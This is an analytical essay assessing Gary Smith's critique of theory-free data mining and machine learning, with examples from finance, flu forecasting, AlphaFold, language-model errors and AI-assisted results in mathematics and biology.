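Smith is too quick to dismiss a similar study by the bank JP Morgan, which linked interest rates to Trump tweets containing words such as "China" and "billion". His whole reply in Mind Matters is "They don't." Investors have obvious reasons to react when a president writes about trade with China, so Smith needs to show that they didn't.

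In *Be Wary of Black-Box Trading Algorithms* (2019), Smith fit the daily level of the S&P 500 in 2016 with models that each used two of 100 made-up variables. The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with the index in 2016 and −0.54 in 2017. The models' average correlation in 2016 was 0.73, whereas independent random numbers would have averaged less than 0.1 over a year of daily data. Smith's variables must have drifted, as stock prices do, so the example mostly shows the danger of comparing variables that drift.

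Smith also criticizes *Good to Great*, a 2001 business book in which Jim Collins looked for traits shared by 11 companies that had beaten the stock market. After publication, five did better than the market and six did worse, about what one would expect from 11 companies picked at random. This counts against using Collins's traits to choose stocks, but it doesn't show that the traits are useless for running a company, because share prices may already have reflected them.

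Smith reports no failed predictions for the insurance, loan and hiring algorithms he discusses. Admiral, a British insurer, planned to set car insurance rates from applicants' Facebook posts, but Facebook blocked the product before it launched. Yongqianbao, a Chinese company, judged loan applicants partly by whether they kept their phones charged. It has since gone out of business, but Smith doesn't show that its borrowers repaid less often than it predicted. Gild rated software engineers by their online activity. Its chief scientist admitted that one of the factors it used was not causal, and a former employee wrote that customers hated the product, but neither statement shows how well the people it recommended did their jobs.

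### What the cases can establish

The paradox of big data describes only one kind of failure, in which a coincidental pattern later disappears. The "debt" rule is probably an example, as are most of the bitcoin correlations that failed the retest. The clearest example may be a minor one from Smith's *Wired* piece. An internet marketer tried several page colours in about a hundred countries and found that teal raised revenue in England. When the company switched to teal there, revenue fell.

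Testing fewer variables would not have prevented Flu Trends' later errors, because people's search behaviour changed after Google built the model. Regularly correcting the model against new CDC data would have helped much more. Competition can make a trading rule unprofitable even when its designers understand exactly why it works.

Apart from the funds, Smith mostly chose cases that had gone badly, which is close to the Feynman trap. These cases show that searching without a theory can fail, but not how often it does. Someone else could collect successes in the same way, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and Google Translate, which the statistician David Spiegelhalter described to Harford as "an amazing achievement".

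A fair count would start with a complete list of data-mined predictions, drawn up before anyone knew the results. It would test them all on later data and compare them with theory-based predictions about the same things. Smith's fund count comes closest, since it covers every fund of its kind and uses real returns, but it lacks a comparison with human-run funds of the same type and age. Even if it had one, we could infer little from it about predictions of flu or loans, because beating the stock market is unusually hard with or without a theory.

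## Whether machine learning can do without theory

In the 2020 paper, Smith uses two sets of pebbles to explain why a pattern needs a reason behind it to be useful for prediction. He first imagines a 3D printer that makes a thousand pebbles and sets the size, shape, colour and density of each one independently. An algorithm that searches them might find that the yellow pebbles are bumpy more often than the others, but a new batch from the same printer probably wouldn't show this pattern. He then imagines pebbles from the bottom of a lake where, for some scientific reason, bumpy pebbles tend to be yellow. Colour then helps to predict bumpiness, even for someone who doesn't know the reason.

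Smith calls such a reason a structural relationship. One thing may cause the other, as when a rise in household income leads to more spending, or both may have a common cause. Smith's example of a common cause, in his November 2025 Mind Matters article, is a student's scores on two tests, which tend to agree because both depend on how well the student knows the material. Each score predicts the other without causing it.

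Anderson could accept all of this, since someone who sorts lake pebbles by colour is acting on a correlation without explaining it. But he didn't say how that person would know that the pebbles came from a lake rather than a printer.

### Predicting and intervening

A barometer falls when air pressure drops, and low pressure often brings storms. A sailor deciding whether to leave harbour needs to know only that storms tend to follow a falling barometer. Someone trying to prevent the storm would need to know what causes it, because forcing the barometer's needle back up would not change the weather.

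*The Book of Why*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin's discussion in Boston Review of Judea Pearl's book on causation, uses the example of car colour and accidents. If cars of one colour have more accidents per year because their owners drive more, the connection should vanish when researchers count accidents per mile. An insurer could still use colour to predict next year's claims, but repainting the cars would not reduce those claims.

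The aspirin trial, which Smith holds up as a model of good science, tested an intervention. Most of Anderson's examples, such as ranking web pages, are closer to prediction. Anderson's slogan that correlation supersedes causation is wrong when the question is what to change. Even for those questions, people can learn that something works before they know how. Because the researchers assigned the pills at random, the trial would have shown that aspirin prevents heart attacks even if nobody had heard of blood clots.

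### How to recognise a lasting pattern

When the only goal is prediction, the two sides disagree mainly about how to tell a lasting pattern from a coincidence without knowing the cause. Smith relies on expert judgement. An algorithm can't judge whether a connection between its variables makes sense because it doesn't understand what they represent, and Smith wrote in 2020 that "only human expertise can do that" at present. The alternative is to keep testing the pattern on new data.

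One of Smith's own examples shows that expert judgement can fail too. In an April 2025 article in Mind Matters, he describes a 1986 newsletter from the investment firm Merrill Lynch that charted the price of oil against the interest rate on long-term government bonds. The correlation was 0.9, and there was a plausible explanation, since oil prices and interest rates both tend to rise during inflation. The analysts suggested that cheaper oil might bring lower rates. Smith objects that interest rates depend on how fast prices are rising, while the chart showed how high the oil price was. If the old relationship had lasted, the bond rate would have been above 30 percent when oil passed $130 a barrel in 2008, but it was 4 percent. When the rate fell to 0.62 percent in 2020, oil would have cost −$26 a barrel, but it cost $41.

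The Merrill Lynch analysts were experts with a theory, and new data exposed their mistake. A better theory could have exposed it sooner, but nobody can be sure in advance that their theory is the better one. Experts also reject real patterns. In the 1840s Ignaz Semmelweis found that deaths from childbed fever fell sharply when doctors washed their hands in a chlorine solution, and many doctors dismissed the finding because it didn't fit their ideas about disease.

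Smith wants both safeguards. In the Fast Company article, he and Funk propose that experts discard obvious coincidences and pick out plausible causal models, which researchers then test repeatedly, ideally in randomized trials. The remaining disagreement is about patterns that keep passing properly run tests even though no expert can make sense of them.

Philosophers have argued about a more abstract version of this question. William Roche and Elliott Sober hold that once the frequencies are known, an explanation adds no evidence. Suppose that 30 percent of people smoked heavily before the age of 50, but 70 percent of those who later got lung cancer did. Learning that someone has lung cancer then raises the probability that the person smoked heavily from 0.3 to 0.7. If we also learn that smoking would explain the cancer, the probability stays at 0.7.

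Frank Cabrera replies in *The Fate of Explanatory Reasoning in the Age of Big Data* (2020) that the argument works at most for inferences from frequency data, and that explanation seems to count directly in other cases. He also argues that nobody should rely on a correlation for prediction without some knowledge of a cause or a law of nature behind it, because the correlation might be a coincidence. As worded, this requirement is stricter than Smith's rule, which requires only that the cause exist. How strict it is depends on what counts as knowing a law. People predicted the tides from the moon long before Newton explained the connection. If a long record of successful predictions is enough to show that a pattern is lawlike, repeated testing can satisfy Cabrera's requirement without any theory of the mechanism.

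In his review of *The Phantom Pattern Problem*, Cabrera agrees with most of what Smith and Cordes say but finds gaps in the argument. He says they leave the idea of causation largely intuitive and say little about how to distinguish a lawlike regularity from one that is true by accident. They also assume that predicting new data is better evidence than fitting old data, although on some accounts of science a hypothesis gains support from explaining what people already know. Smith has a good answer to this last objection, since he showed in his simulations that a good fit means very little after a wide search.

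Rudy Hirschheim, who works in information systems, calls Smith's "fool's gold" article insightful in his comment on it, *The attack on understanding* (2020), but argues that academic theory doesn't produce understanding any more than big data does. In his view, theory in his field supplies supposed relationships between variables, while understanding means knowing how to use such knowledge in practice. The Merrill Lynch analysts are a fair example, since they had a relationship and a story about it but didn't know when the relationship would stop working.

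### The theory inside AlphaFold

AlphaFold is the best case for relying on tests. Google DeepMind built it to predict the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids, a problem biologists had failed to solve for decades. AlphaFold 2 learned from proteins whose shapes were already known. In a 2020 assessment called CASP14, many of its predictions were about as accurate as structures determined in the laboratory.

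Smith and Funk call this kind of achievement "amazing" in Fast Company but say people exaggerate its consequences. They cite the drug researcher Derek Lowe, who points out that finding the shapes of proteins is not the bottleneck in drug discovery. Lowe's point usefully corrects the headlines, but it doesn't bear on whether AlphaFold's predictions are reliable.

They also quote Jennifer Listgarten, a computational biologist at Berkeley, on why the problem suited DeepMind. It was easy to define in numbers, there were enough data to train a complex model, and researchers could check the model on held-out proteins whose structures they knew. Listgarten says that very few scientific problems meet all three conditions. The check on held-out proteins is a form of holdout testing, which Smith considers a weak safeguard. It was a strong safeguard here because the CASP organisers kept the experimental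 structures secret until the teams had submitted their predictions, so nobody could keep adjusting a model until it passed. Forecasting bitcoin is just as easy to define, but bitcoin's price history is short and nobody can produce more of it.

AlphaFold still relied on theory. In *The Immortal Science of ML*, the philosopher Mel Andrews (2025) argues that every use of machine learning in science involves theory, which researchers add when they formulate the problem, collect the data, design and train the model, and judge the results. AlphaFold compares a protein with its evolutionary relatives because amino acids that tend to change together are often in contact in the folded protein. Biologists had a reason to look for this correlation. DeepMind also designed the network specifically for proteins and, during training, penalised predictions that broke the known geometry of chemical bonds.

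Andrews contrasts this with a popular method for studying which genes are active in which cells. Researchers measure thousands of genes in up to millions of cells, then use algorithms to compress the measurements into a two-dimensional coloured plot whose clusters are supposed to represent cell types. Supporters liked the method partly because it seemed to need so little human input. In 2021 Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tried it on a shape they already knew. The shape was unrecognisable in the plot, and the method had created groups that didn't exist.

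The no free lunch theorem supports Andrews's general point. If every possible world is equally likely, no learning algorithm predicts new cases better than any other on average, so an algorithm that does well must rely on assumptions that suit the actual world. Those assumptions can be minimal, though, such as Norvig's assumption that the future will resemble the past. Andrews counts any knowledge or concept of the subject as theory, whereas Smith means a stated reason why two particular things should be related. AlphaFold's designers had plenty of theory in Andrews's sense, but they didn't have to explain how each sequence folds, because the network learned that from data.

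Andrews therefore supports Smith's conclusion that science needs theory but, like Pereira and Norvig, denies that machine learning is a search without it. If Andrews is right, the useful question about any system is whether its assumptions are good.

### From numbers to words

In the 2024 Fast Company article, Smith and Funk applied the argument to large language models, which they called "prone to generating confident garbage" because the models don't know what words mean. In April 2025, Smith wrote in Mind Matters that they are data-mining algorithms but "can go beyond simple correlations" because they can generate explanations for the patterns they find. He gave ChatGPT the Merrill Lynch figures and asked whether either variable could predict the other. ChatGPT cited research linking bond yields to changes in the price of oil but concluded that yields predict the price itself. Smith says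 the analysts had made the same mistake, but that people can learn the general principle and apply it elsewhere.

In January 2026, Smith set out the argument more fully in Mind Matters. Language models, he wrote, search for patterns in words instead of numbers without understanding how the words relate to the real world, so they can't tell whether a statement is true. His examples include an Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer the wrong rules for bereavement fares, after which the airline lost the resulting court case, and a car dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a $76,000 Chevrolet for $1. He thinks larger models will have the same weakness. Training by experts can improve particular answers, but he argues that following instructions is not general intelligence, that the experts can't anticipate every question, and that many real decisions depend on subjective probabilities the models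 can't supply reliably.

This is a different argument from the paradox of big data. The chatbot's fare rules were plausible but false from the start, unlike a coincidental correlation that disappears in new data. The paradox also concerns adding variables, while more text mostly adds observations. Models trained on more text have generally become better at predicting text they haven't seen, when one would expect them to get worse if they were collecting more coincidences. Smith's case against language models therefore depends on his claim that a system can't learn what is true from words alone.

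Besides having experts write or grade answers, developers train models on mathematics and programming problems whose solutions a computer can check. This gives the model feedback on whether its answer was correct, without anyone having to anticipate the questions users will later ask.

Smith's best-known recent test used a joke by the comedian Will Rogers, who said that when the "Okies" left Oklahoma for California, they raised the average intelligence of both states. Both averages would rise if the migrants were below average in Oklahoma but above average in California. Suppose three Oklahomans score 90, 100 and 110 on a test and two Californians score 70 and 80. If the Oklahoman with 90 moves, Oklahoma's average rises from 100 to 105 and California's from 75 to 80.

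In November 2025 Smith reported in Mind Matters that he had asked GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, to explain the joke six times, starting a new chat each time. Five of the explanations were wrong. One claimed that California's average rose even though the newcomers were less intelligent than the Californians, which is impossible. The failure is striking because the web is full of correct explanations. But Smith used only one prompt, and OpenAI has since replaced the model. The one correct answer also suggests that GPT-5 was inconsistent rather than incapable, which supports Smith's claim that such systems are unreliable better than his claim that they don't know what an average is.

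Lists of AI failures also go out of date quickly. *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do*, a 2024 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, revisits a 2021 magazine article that listed common sense as a supposed weakness of AI. In the article's example, a man orders a steak in a restaurant and leaves a big tip, and the AI has to work out what he ate. Three years later, GPT-4 got most such questions right. The post concedes that GPT-4 was bad at causal inference but adds that people are too, citing baseball announcers who decide after ten turns at bat that a player can't handle pressure.

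### A counterexample in mathematics

The mathematical results of 2026 are much harder for Smith to explain. One concerns the Jacobian conjecture, which is about polynomial maps. These are rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space near each point. If it is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map never folds or crushes the space around a point. The conjecture was that another polynomial map can then always reverse the first. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, Ludwig Kraus stated the two-dimensional version in 1884 and Ott-Heinrich Keller extended it to any number of dimensions in 1939. Several well-known mathematicians later claimed proofs that contained errors.

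In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends three different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. Anyone can confirm this with a short calculation. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also checked it with proof-checking software in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They note that the announcement credits another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question.

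Checking the map was far easier than finding it. The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog *What's new*, that a map of this kind requires more than a thousand coefficients to cancel out, far more than there are coefficients to adjust, so he thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. The answer wasn't in the training text either, since nobody had known it. Luck alone would not have been enough with so many possible maps, although a defender of Smith could rightly say that mathematicians publicise the successes and forget the failed attempts. Whether or not the model understood what it was doing, its work would count as good mathematical reasoning in a person.

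None of this supports Anderson's claim that correlation can replace theory, because a counterexample is not a correlation. Mathematicians still regard the two-dimensional version of the conjecture as open, even though they have confirmed it for polynomials up to degree 100. They also wanted to know why the counterexample worked. Tao's explanation starts from the fact that a cubic polynomial with three different factors can be split into a linear and a quadratic part in three ways, which gives the three points. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, complain that the AI gave no explanation and offer a partial one, which accounts for the terms that appear in the formula but not for their coefficients.

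A couple of days after the announcement, the mathematician John D. Cook asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before the counterexample appeared. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample (Cook 2026, *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*). Its training data presumably ended before the news, so the error is weak evidence about its ability to reason, but it is the kind of confident false statement that Smith warns about.

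### Discoveries in biology

Anthropic's search for new DNA systems is closer to what Anderson had in mind. In September 2026 the company said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. In early October, CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reported that the new system's function was still unknown.

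Like Venter's new species, the system may be a real discovery that nobody can yet explain. That supports Anderson's modest claim and gives biologists hypotheses to test. But the agents could recognise that the system resembled CRISPR only because biologists had already worked out what CRISPR is. People may also have guided the search. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that the agents had received more human direction than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told The New York Times in September that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them.

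Claude's protein designs have been tested more directly. Binders are small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many modern drugs do, and designing one from scratch used to take months. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, from August 2026, two outside firms made and tested Claude's designs, and some of the best bound several times more tightly than any previously published. Designing a binder is a step closer to a drug than predicting a protein's shape, although a molecule that binds well can still fail as a medicine for many other reasons. Theory and computing had not replaced experiment, since the laboratory tests still took weeks.

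### Errors that remain

Smith is right that language models still make mistakes on ordinary factual questions, but he overlooks that more dependable tools can reduce these errors. Anthropic's *agents in biology* describes a test in which AI agents had to fetch genetic sequences from a public database of viruses. Even the strongest models were not accurate enough to build a reliable data set. When the researchers gave the agents a conventional program that retrieves the same records every time, accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent. The improvement required neither a larger model nor more expert training.

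Such a tool helps only when the right answer is already in a database, and what a patient has just told a doctor is not. Smith's January 2026 list in Mind Matters includes a study of Whisper, OpenAI's speech transcription program, as a way to keep records of these conversations. The study found that Whisper often made up whole phrases and sentences, many of them potentially harmful. Mathematicians could check the Jacobian counterexample without trusting the model that found it, but a doctor who reads a transcript weeks later would need a recording or a very clear memory of the conversation to check it.
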